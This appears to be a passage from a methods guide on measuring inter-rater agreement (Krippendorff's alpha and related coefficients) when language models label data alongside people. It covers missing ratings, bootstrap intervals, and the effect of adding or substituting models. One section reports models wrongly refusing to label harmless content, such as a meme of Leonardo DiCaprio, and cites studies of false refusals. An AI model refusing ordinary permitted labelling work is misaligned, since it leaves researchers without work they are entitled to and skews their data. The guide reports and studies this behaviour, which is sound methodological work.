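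The simulations by Zapf and colleagues support using alpha only when the gaps in the ratings are random. They also did not cover tables in which one category is rare or the raters use the categories at very different rates, and both are common when a language model rates alongside humans.

### Gaps as a category, and items with one rating

Some researchers count "missing" as one more category. De Raadt and colleagues found that this greatly understates agreement. When kappa was 0.80 without gaps, random gaps in 10% of each rater's labels lowered the average kappa to about 0.56, and gaps in 30% lowered it to about 0.30. When one rater's label is missing, the other's usually isn't, so the calculation counts a disagreement. The same error happens by accident when software reads a missing-value code such as 99 as a label.

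Gwet's AC1 leaves an item with only one rating out of the observed agreement, as alpha does, but includes it in the expected agreement because the rating helps show how often raters use each category. In the 4-by-12 example from the previous section, the only such item is item 12, which has a single rating of 3. AC1 is 0.7754 with that rating and would be 0.7752 without it.

The extra information rarely changes much. In simulations by de Raadt and colleagues, a version of Cohen's kappa that Gwet built on the same principle performed almost the same as deleting the incomplete items. They also warn that the formula for this kappa in the 2012 and 2014 editions of Gwet's handbook is wrong and often gives values that are substantially too high. The correction is on the book's errata page.

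### Gaps that fall on particular items

In *Comparison studies on agreement coefficients with emphasis on missing data*, De Raadt mentions raters who leave an item blank because the category they need does not exist or because they don't fully understand an existing category. Both problems are likely to affect the other raters too, so the skipped items are often the ones on which the panel would have disagreed.

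Suppose two people label 100 items with two equally common labels, so D_e is about 0.5. They disagree on 5% of 80 easy items and 30% of 20 hard ones, for 4 + 6 = 10 disagreements. D_o is therefore 0.10, and human-only alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.5 = 0.80. If one person now skips half of the hard items, those 10 items have only one rating each and drop out of the calculation, unless a model or a third person has also rated them. The remaining 90 items have about 7 disagreements, and alpha rises to 0.84 even though neither person has become more reliable.

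Warrens and colleagues simulated this kind of loss for weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered categories. They split 100 items into a high-agreement half and a lower-agreement half, and removed ratings three times as often from the second. Kappa calculated on the items with no missing ratings was 0.018 to 0.028 too high. But their figures for the heavier losses look too small. In one of their tables, where the true kappa is 0.80, removing 5% of each rater's labels from the high-agreement half and 15% from the other should make kappa about 0.02 too high, as they report. Removing 15% and 45% should make it about 0.08 too high, but they report 0.026.

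Selective gaps can lower measured agreement as well as raise it. When Warrens and colleagues let only ratings in the lowest category go missing, kappa on the items with no missing ratings was usually too low, by as much as 0.046. Such gaps change how common the categories appear to be, and therefore the agreement expected by chance. In a similar test of nominal labels, de Raadt and colleagues found errors in both directions. In one case where only one rater had missing ratings, kappa was 0.061 above its true value of 0.40.

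### Refusals, unusable output and filters

A model's rating can be missing because the model declines to answer, its answer doesn't fit the codebook, or the provider's filter blocks the request. All three leave an empty cell, but they affect different items.

Refusals can be very common on sensitive material. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked the model to decide whether memes were hateful, and it refused 144 of the 487 they could process. The refused memes included a picture of Adolf Hitler but also a popular, harmless picture of Leonardo DiCaprio, so a researcher can't simply record each refusal as "hateful".

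Refusals also tend to depend on the content. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on rewriting hateful posts in inoffensive language. With a few exceptions, the posts that the models wrongly refused were more toxic than the average post in the same dataset. This is only indirect evidence about labelling, because the task was rewriting. But if a labelling model behaves the same way, its missing ratings will be concentrated in one category.

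How often a model gives unusable output depends heavily on the model and the task. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports the share of answers from 18 models that did not correspond to any valid category. This share was at or near zero for most combinations of model and task, but it reached 34% for the smallest Gemma 3 model on a fake-news task. Larger models do not always fail less often. On two politeness tasks, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed on about 7% of items, while the smallest one almost never failed.

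Many of these answers can be recovered. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge whether feedback on students' programs was valid, and 9.7% of the judgments had missing or mismatched fields. They cut this to 3.5% by standardising labels, for example changing "incorrect" to "invalid", and matching answers to the right piece of feedback. The repairs also improved a majority vote among the models, reducing its largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points. The vote called feedback valid only if at least eight of the 14 models judged it valid, so a missing judgment had the same effect as a judgment of "invalid".

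Filter blocks are easy to mistake for technical faults. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), DeepSeek's service often reported a block as an invalid request, with error code 400 and the message "Content Exists Risk", even though the request had the correct format. A script that discards failed requests would delete the items that the filter blocked as risky. The data should therefore include the raw response or error message beside the label.

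### Why a refusal can raise alpha

The example now adds a model to the two people and their 100 items, and keeps D_e at 0.5. The model differs from each person on 5% of the easy items, the same rate at which the people differ from each other. It would differ from each person on 40% of the hard items, while the people differ from each other on 30%.

If the model answers everything, each item has three pairs of raters. The average disagreement is 0.05 on an easy item and (0.30 + 0.40 + 0.40)/3 = 0.367 on a hard one. Then

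D_o = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.367 = 0.113

and mixed-panel alpha is 1 − 0.113/0.5 = 0.77, slightly below the human-only 0.80.

If the model refuses all the hard items, the 80 easy items have three ratings each, or 240 in total, and the 20 hard items have two each, or 40 in total. Alpha weights items by their number of ratings, so

D_o = (240 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.30) / 280 = 0.086

and alpha is 0.83. The refusals have turned a small fall into a small rise.

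Alpha rose from 0.80 to 0.83 because the hard items lost weight. The model rated the easy items but not the hard ones, so the hard items' share of the total weight fell from 20% to 14%. The model's own disagreements on the hard items were also missing from the table, but that alone would have left alpha at 0.80. The people's labels did not change, and on the items it rated, the model agreed with them exactly as well as they agreed with each other.

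Other treatments of the same 20 refusals give quite different results:

| Treatment of the refused items | Weight of the hard items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0% | 0.90 |
| Keep them, weighting each item by its number of pairs | 8% | 0.86 |
| Keep them, weighting each item by its number of ratings (alpha) | 14% | 0.83 |
| Keep them, weighting all items equally (as AC1 does) | 20% | 0.80 |
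| Count "refused" as a third category | 20% | about 0.66 |

None of them recovers the 0.77 that the full table would have given, because the necessary ratings don't exist. In *Sparse Probability of Agreement*, Nørregaard and Derczynski derive weights that make raw agreement vary as little as possible from sample to sample. When they assume no knowledge of how common the categories are, the result is almost the same as weighting by pairs. Weighting by pairs is sensible when ratings are missing at random, but here it moves the coefficient further from 0.77.

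Real refusals will follow this pattern to varying degrees, but the main assumption is plausible. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found, across four labelling tasks, that disagreement among people was one of the best predictors of whether a model would agree with them. D_e also changes in real data. If the refused posts are mostly hateful and hateful posts are rare, the hateful label becomes even rarer among the remaining ratings, so D_e falls, which offsets part of the rise in alpha.

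### Detecting selective gaps and limiting their effect

The first check is to count missing ratings by rater and by type of item, such as topic, source, text length or the label that the people gave. If nothing marks items as hard in advance, disagreement between people is a useful substitute. In the example, the model refused 6 of the 10 items on which the people differed (60%) but only 14 of the 90 on which they agreed (16%), which is strong evidence that the missing ratings are selective. The count should separate refusals, blocks and unusable answers, because better formatting will reduce only the unusable answers. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends a structured output format that enforces the allowed answers, and a log of each prompt version with its agreement statistics.

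Classifying the responses takes some care, because a model may hedge or give only a partial answer. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, two people independently coded 100 responses and then settled their disagreements. The study used those labels to test how well models classify refusals. A few dozen double-coded responses would be enough to show whether a simple search for apologies misses many refusals.

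On the 80 complete items, meaning those the model also answered, human-only alpha and mixed-panel alpha are both 0.90, so the apparent improvement from 0.80 to 0.83 disappears. This result applies only to easy items, so a report should also give the human-only alpha on the items the model refused, which is 1 − 0.30/0.5 = 0.40. The model did as well as a person on the easy items, but there is no evidence of how it would do on the rest.

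#### When a refusal is a label

A non-answer sometimes carries information. *Validation of the Equine Behaviour Assessment and Research Questionnaire (E-BARQ)* kept horse owners' answers of "not applicable" and "not observed" as labels and treated only skipped questions as missing. For ordinal analyses, it ranked both answers below "never". This is harder to defend, because an owner who has not observed a behaviour has not reported that it is rare.

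Raters in *An investigation into the avoidability of adverse drug reactions* could call a case "unassessable". The study calculated agreement with and without those cases. It also defined extreme disagreement as one rater choosing "unassessable" when another had reached a verdict, which treats "unassessable" as a judgment about the case. Reporting both agreement figures is a good solution when the meaning of such an answer is disputable.

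Whether to count a model's non-answer as a category depends on whether the human raters had the same option. They can choose "cannot tell" if the codebook includes it, but they have no equivalent of a safety refusal, so counting a refusal as a category guarantees a mismatch with every person on that item. Counting refusals this way produces the 0.66 in the table above. That figure may still be useful to someone who needs a label for every item and counts each refusal as a failure, but it doesn't measure how similarly the raters read the texts.

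#### Bounds

A researcher can also calculate the highest and lowest alpha possible if the model had rated every item. With two labels, the model must match one person and contradict the other on the six hard items where the people differ. Alpha would be 0.84 if the model matched both people on all 14 hard items where they agree, and 0.65 if it contradicted them on all 14. The calculated value of 0.83 is therefore close to the highest possible, but with complete ratings alpha could have either risen or fallen from 0.80.

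Bounds this wide settle little, but a small extension makes them more informative. Let q be the share of hard items on which the model would have differed from each person. The average disagreement on a hard item is then (0.30 + 2q)/3, and

alpha = 0.88 − 0.267q

Adding the model would have raised alpha above 0.80 only if q were below 0.30, the rate at which the people differ from each other. To reach 0.83, q would have to be about 0.19. Readers can judge whether a model that refused these items would have matched people that much better than they matched one another. If there are more than two categories, or some labels are more common than others, the researcher should fill in the missing ratings and recalculate D_e for each case.

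Missing ratings can also be filled with predicted labels. Warrens and colleagues tested predictive mean matching, which replaces a missing rating with one from an item that has a similar predicted value, and repeats this several times. When they gave it the variable that determined which ratings were missing, its error was at most 0.015, compared with up to 0.028 for deleting incomplete items. The method can't help if the reason for the refusals is unrecorded. Predicting a model's labels on hard items from its labels on easy ones also assumes much of what the study set out to measure.

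### Bootstrap confidence intervals

Even a table without gaps gives an uncertain alpha, because another sample of items would have given another value. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the one at hand. Zapf and colleagues used this version:

1. Draw items at random from the table until the new sample has as many items as the original. Return each item after drawing it, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. Every drawn item brings all its ratings and all its gaps.
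2. Calculate D_o, D_e and alpha for the new sample.
3. Repeat the first two steps at least 1,000 times.
4. Sort the resulting alphas and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The ends of the remaining range are the 95% confidence interval.

The 4-by-12 example has 11 items with at least two ratings and an alpha of 0.743. One possible draw contains items 2 and 6 twice each, omits items 1 and 11, and has an alpha of 0.56. Another contains items 3 and 10 twice each, omits items 2 and 6, and has an alpha of 0.94. Item 6, on which all four raters differ, is absent from about 35% of draws. An interval for a table this small is bound to be wide.

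The procedure draws whole items because the ratings on an item are related. Item 6 adds 12 pairs to the coincidence matrix, but they all come from four people's reactions to one text. If that text had not been in the sample, all 12 would be missing. A bootstrap that draws single pairs treats them as 12 independent pieces of evidence, so its intervals are too narrow.

Krippendorff's own bootstrap has this problem. It draws from the coincidence matrix instead of the items and holds D_e fixed. When Zapf and colleagues tried it on simulated samples of 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time, so they abandoned it. Widely used add-ons for SPSS and SAS include this method. Hayes and Krippendorff proposed the same method, so the probabilities they gave for their newspaper example, such as a 1% chance that true alpha was below 0.70, probably imply too much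 certainty.

Across the 81 complete settings, the bootstrap over whole items had coverage close to 95%. Coverage was somewhat lower with three raters than with five or ten, and was closest to 95% with 200 items. Many studies that add a model as a rater have only two or three human raters, so their intervals are likely to be slightly too narrow.

Rare labels can also make alpha undefined. If only 3 of 100 items have received a positive label from anyone, about 5% of bootstrap draws will contain none of them. Every rating in such a draw is the same, so alpha is 0/0. Software that returns 1 in this case, as NLTK does, will raise the upper end of the interval. The researcher should report how many such draws there were.

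The interval reflects uncertainty about the items and treats the raters as fixed. It becomes wider if the raters are also treated as a sample from a larger group. For the 4-by-12 example, Gwet's formula gives an interval from 0.42 to 1 for these four raters and from 0.31 to 1 for raters in general. In a mixed panel, the people may represent others who could have done the work, but the model is usually one particular system. Drawing raters at random as if they all came from one population would ignore that difference.

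A researcher comparing human-only alpha with mixed-panel alpha should calculate both on each draw and record the difference, because separate intervals don't show how closely the two values move together. In the example of two people and 100 items, the interval around the human-only alpha of 0.80 runs from roughly 0.68 to 0.92, far wider than the 0.03 changes the model produced. Much of that width comes from which items were sampled, which affects both panels alike.

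Selectively missing ratings can distort alpha even when its interval is narrow. Each draw copies the refusals along with the ratings, so the interval forms around 0.83, and a larger sample with the same pattern of refusals would only narrow it around that figure.

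## Adding one model to a human panel

Alpha compares ratings in pairs, so a model that rates an item adds one pair for each person who rated it and leaves the pairs between people unchanged. Alpha for the mixed panel therefore depends on both how much people differ from one another and how much they differ from the model, and the number of people determines the weight of each. The model can also change the expected disagreement and bring in items that previously had too few ratings to count.

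### The pair formula

Suppose that h people and one model rate every item. Each item then has h(h − 1)/2 pairs of people and h pairs of one person and the model, which makes h(h + 1)/2 pairs in all. Write D_HH for the average disagreement between two people and D_HM for the average disagreement between a person and the model. The observed disagreement of the mixed panel is the average over all the pairs:

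D_o = [(h − 1) × D_HH + 2 × D_HM] / (h + 1)

When one model joins h human raters, it is in 2/(h + 1) of all rater pairs. That is two-thirds with two humans, but less than a fifth with ten.

Take two people who differ on 10% of items, a model that differs from each of them on 15%, and an expected disagreement of 0.5. Human-only alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.5 = 0.80, and human–model alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.70. If larger panels of people also differ from one another and from the model at these rates, adding the model has the following effect:

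| People on the panel | Share of pairs with the model | D_o | Mixed-panel alpha | Fall from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.133 | 0.733 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.117 | 0.767 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.109 | 0.782 | 0.018 |

The model labels the same way in every row. A reader who saw a fall of 0.067 in one study and 0.018 in another could easily conclude that the second study had a better model, when it only had more human raters.

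*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, lists the number of raters among the reasons why agreement scores are not always comparable. For alpha, the problem comes mainly from mixing human raters with a model. Adding a person who differed from each existing rater on 10% of items would leave D_o at 0.10 and alpha at 0.80, whether the panel had two people or ten.

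If D_e stays the same, the formula simplifies to a statement about the alphas themselves:

mixed-panel alpha − human-only alpha = 2/(h + 1) × (human–model alpha − human-only alpha)

Under this condition, alpha falls when the model differs from people more than people differ from one another, and rises when it differs less. With two or more people, the change in alpha is always smaller than the gap between human–model and human-only alpha. The formula covers only one model. A second would add pairs of models, which can agree for reasons specific to models.

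### Recovering human–model alpha from a published figure

Many studies report only the human-only and mixed-panel values. A reader who knows the number of people can work backwards:

human–model alpha = human-only alpha + (h + 1)/2 × (mixed-panel alpha − human-only alpha)

For the panel of ten, this gives 0.80 − 5.5 × 0.018 = 0.70, the correct value. The other two rows also give 0.70.

The calculation also magnifies any error in the published figures. If the study of ten people had rounded its alphas to 0.80 and 0.78, the human–model value could lie anywhere from 0.64 to 0.74. With two people, the same rounding would give a range only about 0.02 wide. Sampling error grows in the same way, so the change in a large panel's alpha is a poor measure of how well one model agrees with the humans.

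*PRAIB*, the benchmark of machine-written peer reviews, gives enough detail for an estimate. Its sample from the 2021 ICLR conference has 377 human reviews of 100 papers, or 3.77 per paper, so the multiplier is 4.77/2, or about 2.4. Alpha for the human reviews alone was 0.367.

| Model added | Mixed-panel alpha | Estimated human–model alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.390 | 0.42 |
| OpenReviewer | 0.332 | 0.28 |
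| Qwen | 0.148 | −0.16 |
| Gemma | 0.141 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek | 0.122 | −0.22 |

According to the estimate, all of the agreement in DeepSeek's mixed-panel value of 0.122 comes from the human reviewers, and DeepSeek's ratings agreed with theirs less than randomly paired ratings would. The mixed value alone looks like weak agreement that includes DeepSeek. The gap between OpenReviewer, a model trained specifically to write reviews, and the three general models below it is also much wider than the mixed figures suggest.

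These estimates are rough because they assume that adding the model leaves D_e unchanged, but DeepSeek gave nearly every paper an 8. *PRAIB* also uses the ordinal distance, so a hundred extra 8s change the distances too. The negative sign is still believable, because a rater who gives every item the same score can't have an alpha above about zero with anyone. Such a score carries no information about the item.

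### When the model uses a label more or less often than people

With two labels, D_e is about 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of positive labels. If people have a base rate of p_H and the model has a base rate of p_M, then

p = (h × p_H + p_M) / (h + 1)

A model whose base rate differs from that of the people therefore changes D_e as well as D_o.

In the earlier example, two people each label 10 of 100 texts positive and differ on 6, which gives an alpha of 0.67. A model then labels 20 texts positive, including nine of each person's ten, so it differs from each person on 12. Observed disagreement rises to (0.06 + 0.12 + 0.12)/3 = 0.10. The panel now has 40 positives among 300 labels, up from 20 among 200, so expected disagreement, D_e, rises from 0.181 to 0.232. Alpha falls to 1 − 0.10/0.232 = 0.57. If D_e had stayed at 0.181, alpha would have fallen to about 0.45.

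Two other models show how much the direction of the difference matters. One labels no texts positive, while the other labels 17 positive, including every text that either person labeled positive.

| Panel | Model's positives | Texts on which the model differs from each person | D_o | D_e | Alpha | Alpha if D_e had stayed at 0.181 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people only | – | – | 0.060 | 0.181 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
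| With a model that over-labels | 20 | 12 | 0.100 | 0.232 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| With a model that never says positive | 0 | 10 | 0.087 | 0.125 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| With a model that includes both people's positives | 17 | 7 | 0.067 | 0.217 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The model that never labels a text positive lowers alpha far more than the model that labels too many texts positive, even though it disagrees with each person on fewer texts. This makes sense if the study is looking for positive texts, since a model that finds none of them is useless. But a researcher who saw only raw disagreement would rank that model as the better of the two.

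In the last row, alpha rises even though the model differs from each person on seven texts and the people differ from each other on only six. *PRAIB* interprets GPT-5's small increases in alpha as a sign that its ratings are more consistent with the human panel than another reviewer's would be. That may be true, but alpha can also rise because the ratings are more spread out. Distinguishing the two explanations requires D_o and D_e for both panels, or at least each rater's base rates.

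Over-labelling can also lower alpha through its effect on D_e, the disagreement expected by chance. When people split a set evenly between two labels, D_e is already near its maximum of 0.5, so a model that strongly prefers either label can only lower it. Such a model lowers alpha both by adding disagreements and by reducing D_e.

The shift in D_e also affects the backward calculation from the previous section. For the model that over-labels, the backward calculation gives a human–model alpha of 0.52, close to the 0.53 calculated directly from one person and the model. For the model that never assigns the positive label, the backward calculation gives 0.12, while the direct calculation gives −0.05. A researcher who has the ratings should always calculate human–model alpha directly.

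### When the model changes the set of items

So far every item has had the same number of human ratings. When the number varies, an item that h people and the model rated adds this to the sum of mismatches in the coincidence matrix:

(h − 1) × d_HH + 2 × d_HM

Here d_HH is the disagreement among the people on that item, and d_HM is their average disagreement with the model. D_o is the sum of these terms divided by the total number of pairable ratings. If only one person rated the item, the first term is zero and human-only alpha excludes the item. Once the model rates it, mixed-panel alpha includes the item, which adds only human–model disagreement.

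In Krippendorff's 4-by-12 table, item 12 has only one rating, a 3 from rater B. Suppose a model rates all 12 items. It follows the majority wherever there is one, labels item 6 as 2, and labels item 12 as 3. The number of pairable ratings rises from 40 to 53, because the model adds 12 and rater B's 3 on item 12 can now be paired. The mismatches add up to 8.5, so D_o is 8.5/53 = 0.160. D_e is 0.772, and alpha rises from 0.743 to 0.792.

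If the model had labelled item 12 as 2 instead of 3, the mismatches would have added up to 10.5 and alpha would have been 0.742. Whether the model appears to improve the panel's agreement or slightly reduce it therefore depends on that one label. If the model had left item 12 blank, alpha would have been 0.784. This is the right comparison for the human-only 0.743, because both values come from items 1 to 11.

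Real projects often have far more single ratings than this. A common way to save money is to have two people rate a small sample and one person rate the rest. Suppose 100 items have two human ratings and 900 have one, and a model then rates all 1,000. The weights in D_o are as follows:

| Items | Kind of pair | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with two people | Human–human | 100 × 1 = 100 | 4.8% |
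| 100 with two people | Human–model | 100 × 2 = 200 | 9.5% |
| 900 with one person | Human–model | 900 × 2 = 1,800 | 85.7% |

Human-only alpha is computed entirely from the first row, and mixed-panel alpha almost entirely from the other two. Calling the difference a change in the panel's agreement is misleading, because mixed-panel alpha is nearly a human–model alpha on a different set of items.

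The difference can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the researcher chose the 100 hardest items for double rating, and people differ on 20% of them. With D_e at 0.5, human-only alpha is 0.60. The model differs from each person on 25% of the hard items, so it does worse than a person there, but it differs from the single rater on only 8% of the 900 easier items. Then

D_o = (100 × 0.20 + 200 × 0.25 + 1,800 × 0.08) / 2,100 = 0.102

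and mixed-panel alpha is 0.80. Alpha has risen by 0.20, although on the only items that allow a comparison, human–model alpha is 0.50 and human-only alpha is 0.60.

### Car advertisements: 108 tasks against 1,301

*Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of features mentioned in British car advertisements. Each rater, usually a master's student, received a phrase from an advertisement and about 16 entries from the manufacturer's catalogue for that car. Raters selected every entry that the phrase referred to, which could be none, one or several. Gemini 3.6 Flash then did the same task with the same lists.

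Each answer is a set of entries, so Ventirozos and colleagues calculated alpha with MASI, a distance function that treats overlapping sets as a smaller disagreement than sets with nothing in common.

| Comparison | Tasks | Identical answers | Alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human–human | 108 | 52.5% | 0.556 | 0.463 to 0.642 |
| Human–model | 1,301 | 67.2% | 0.679 | 0.653 to 0.706 |

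The model seems to agree with people more than they agree with one another, and the intervals don't overlap. But the intervals account only for the chance selection of tasks within each row, not for any difference in difficulty between the 108 tasks and the 1,301. Ventirozos and colleagues recognise that the two rows come from different samples and claim only that the model is as reliable as an additional human rater.

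Their other results show how much the mix of tasks could matter. The model's answer was identical to the person's 82.3% of the time when the person had selected no entries, 74.2% when they had selected one, 34.1% when they had selected two or three, and 13.8% when they had selected more. Tasks with two or more selected entries made up 22% of the 1,301. If they had made up half, the model's overall rate of identical answers would have been roughly 55%, close to the human–human figure of 52.5%. A plausible difference in the makeup of the 108 tasks would therefore be enough to explain most of the model's lead, though these results don't show that those tasks were harder.

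The human–model row has another advantage because Ventirozos and colleagues developed the model's instructions on the same 1,301 tasks, comparing different versions with the human answers. Agreement would probably be somewhat lower on tasks not used to develop the instructions.

They did not report a mixed-panel alpha, and one would have been uninformative. If the 108 tasks were all among the 1,301, pairs of people would have had about 4% of the weight. With D_e unchanged, adding the model would have appeared to raise alpha from 0.56 to about 0.67, essentially the human–model figure. A better comparison would use only the 108 tasks, where each person's answer can be compared with both another person's and the model's. The labels should already exist, because the model later repeated all 5,440 ratings in this stage of the project. The interval would be wide, but this comparison would address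 the question directly.

### Addition and substitution

Substitution, as He and colleagues do it, avoids some of these problems. The panel size and the pattern of missing ratings stay the same, so no additional items become pairable.

Averaged over replacing each of the h people in turn, the observed disagreement is

D_o = [(h − 2) × D_HH + 2 × D_HM] / h

With substitution, the model takes part in 2/h of the pairs instead of 2/(h + 1). In the first example, with disagreements of 0.10 and 0.15, substitution gives an alpha of 0.70 for a panel of two, 0.76 for five and 0.78 for ten. For a panel of two, the result is human–model alpha. For larger panels, it still blends human–human and human–model agreement, and the model's effect still shrinks as the panel grows.

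He and colleagues derive the same dependence on panel size, and their experiments show how strong it can be. As a control, they replaced people with random labels. This lowered alpha from 0.199 to 0.164 in a group of 19 people rating films, but only from 0.098 to 0.090 in a group of 43 people judging the truth of political statements. Replacing people in the second group with GPT-4o mini gave an alpha of 0.100. This nearly unchanged alpha is weak evidence that the model labels as people do, because even random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008. Statistical tests based on substitution must account for this lack of sensitivity.

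Substitution also depends on who leaves. In the 4-by-12 table, the model described above gives these results:

| Person replaced | Alpha |
|---|---|
| None | 0.743 |
| Rater A | 0.763 |
| Rater B | 0.743 |
| Rater C | 0.892 |
| Rater D | 0.761 |
| Average of the four replacements | 0.790 |

Replacing rater B leaves alpha unchanged, because the model gives the same label as B on every item that B rated. Replacing rater C raises alpha a great deal, because C was the only rater who disagreed with the majority on items 2 and 8. The model is the same in each case, so the alpha of 0.892 mostly reflects the removal of C's ratings. A study that reports only its best replacement, or replaces only its least reliable human rater, will make any reasonable model look good.

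This matters for *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, where between two and five people scored each student's answer and one of them often used the scores differently from the others. Replacing that person with the model could raise agreement even if the model were mediocre. The model's effect on alpha also depends on the panel size. After the substitution, it belongs to the only pair of raters for an answer that two people scored, but to four of the ten pairs for an answer that five scored. Equal changes in alpha on two of the tasks therefore need not mean that the model agrees equally well with the human raters.

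How raters use the labels affects agreement when one rater replaces another, just as it does when a rater is added. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, a 2026 study of the language model Minerva-7B, first had a person and a model rate 50 responses on a five-level scale, then replaced the model with a second person.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports that replacing one of the two people with the model raised kappa on the five-level scale from 0.42 to 0.45, although another passage gives 0.54. When the five levels were merged into two, the same replacement lowered kappa from 0.76 to 0.68. The model had used only three of the five labels, while one person used four and the other used all five. It had apparently drawn the main boundary much as the first person did but ignored the finer distinctions. Fifty judgements are too few to be confident about differences this small,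 but the reversal is a good reason to check which labels a model never uses.

Substituting the model for one human rater suits a project that plans to hire one fewer person and wants to know how that would affect agreement. Adding the model keeps all the human ratings, so it is the better choice when there are only two or three people. Human–model alpha is more informative than either method about how closely the model matches people.

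### A fair comparison

A fair comparison calculates human-only alpha and human–model alpha from the same items, with the same missing ratings. Both figures include an item only if at least two people and the model rated it, so any item the model left blank is dropped from the human-only figure too. Each remaining human rating can then be compared with other people's ratings of the same item and with the model's.

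In the 4-by-12 table, items 1 to 11 qualify, and they have 40 human ratings. The average disagreement between a rating and the other people's ratings on the same item is 8/40 = 0.200, which is the human-only D_o. The model differs from rater C on items 2 and 8, and from A, C and D on item 6, so its average disagreement with people is 5/40 = 0.125. Dividing each average by the human-only D_e of 0.779 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an agreement of 0.743 for people with one another and 0.840 for people with the model.

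If both figures use the same D_e, any difference between them comes from observed disagreement alone. Standard software instead calculates a new D_e for each set of ratings. Either method is acceptable if the researcher states which one was used and reports D_o, D_e and each rater's base rates. In the example of the model that never assigns the positive label, the separate calculation gives a human–model alpha of −0.05 and the shared D_e gives 0.45, so the choice can determine how well the model appears to agree with the humans. The separate value is the better guide in that example because the shared D_e obscures the model's failure to identify any positive texts.

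Raw agreement should appear beside both alphas, because the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. In one comparison in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, a model agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another (74.8% compared with 79.2%), but its alpha was slightly higher (0.602 compared with 0.585). Differences in label frequencies or averaging alpha over many categories can cause such a reversal.

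The human raters and the model should also have the same instructions. Nakamura and colleagues worked from the same codebooks as their models and deliberately did not discuss difficult cases beforehand, because discussion would have given them shared interpretations that the models lacked. Many projects do train their raters through such discussions, with good reason, but the researcher should then write the resulting decisions into the codebook before the model sees it. Otherwise, information that the model never received raises the human-only alpha, and a lower human–model alpha partly reflects the missing instructions.

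## Raters who are not independent: several models, repeated runs, and people who saw the model's labels

Agreement is evidence of reliability only if the raters worked independently, and you can't tell from alpha whether they did. If one rater copies another's labels, every copied label counts as a match when alpha is calculated.

Raters are independent if nothing except the item and the codebook makes their labels agree. They may still agree on nearly everything, because they are reading the same texts. Studies with models can violate independence by counting several runs of one model as separate raters, by using models with the same labeling tendencies, or by showing people the model's labels before they choose their own.

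### Several models on one panel

With h people and L models rating every item, each item has h(h − 1)/2 human–human pairs, hL human–model pairs and L(L − 1)/2 model–model pairs. If D_MM is the average disagreement between two models, the observed disagreement of the whole panel is

D_o = [h(h − 1) × D_HH + 2hL × D_HM + L(L − 1) × D_MM] / [(h + L)(h + L − 1)]

With one model, the last term is zero and this becomes the formula from the previous section.

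This example uses three people and the rates from the previous section's first example: 10% disagreement between people, 15% between a person and the model, and an expected disagreement of 0.5. The researcher enters identical copies of the model's labels as extra raters, so D_MM is 0.

| Copies of the model | Human–human pairs | Human–model pairs | Model–model pairs | D_o | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
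| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.110 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 45 | 0.062 | 0.88 |

The first copy lowers alpha, as a single model did in the previous section. Each further copy adds perfect matches with the earlier copies, and the number of these matches grows with the square of L. Four copies bring alpha back to 0.80, and ten raise it above the value for the people alone, even though the model is a worse rater than they are. Even random labels would have this effect if copied enough times, and a hundred copies of one random set would raise alpha to 0.94.

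As the number of models, L, grows, mixed-panel alpha approaches 1 − D_MM/D_e, the agreement of the models with one another. With many models, alpha therefore mostly measures whether the models agree, however the people rated the items.

Missing ratings can make this worse. Alpha uses only items with at least two ratings, so two models, unlike one, can add items that no person rated. Suppose three people and two models rate 100 items, and the two models alone rate another 900. The 100 shared items have 500 ratings and the other 900 have 1,800, so items that no person rated carry 78% of the weight in D_o, while pairs of human ratings carry less than 7%.

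### Agreement and shared errors among models

With real models, the size of this effect depends on how much they have in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. For a second set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

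Random choice is a low bar, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure is also useless for yes-or-no labels, where two raters who are both wrong always give the same label. For those labels, researchers usually record each rater's errors as 1 and correct labels as 0, then calculate the correlation ρ between the two lists. If the average correlation among n raters is ρ, their average error varies from sample to sample as much as it would with

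n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. This is the effective number of raters. With no correlation it equals n, and for identical copies it is 1. However many raters join, it can't exceed 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it differed from their majority. *SynthAVE* (2026) made a similar calculation for 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for e-commerce data. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better. One panel had five small open models with two prompts each, and another had three much stronger models from different companies.

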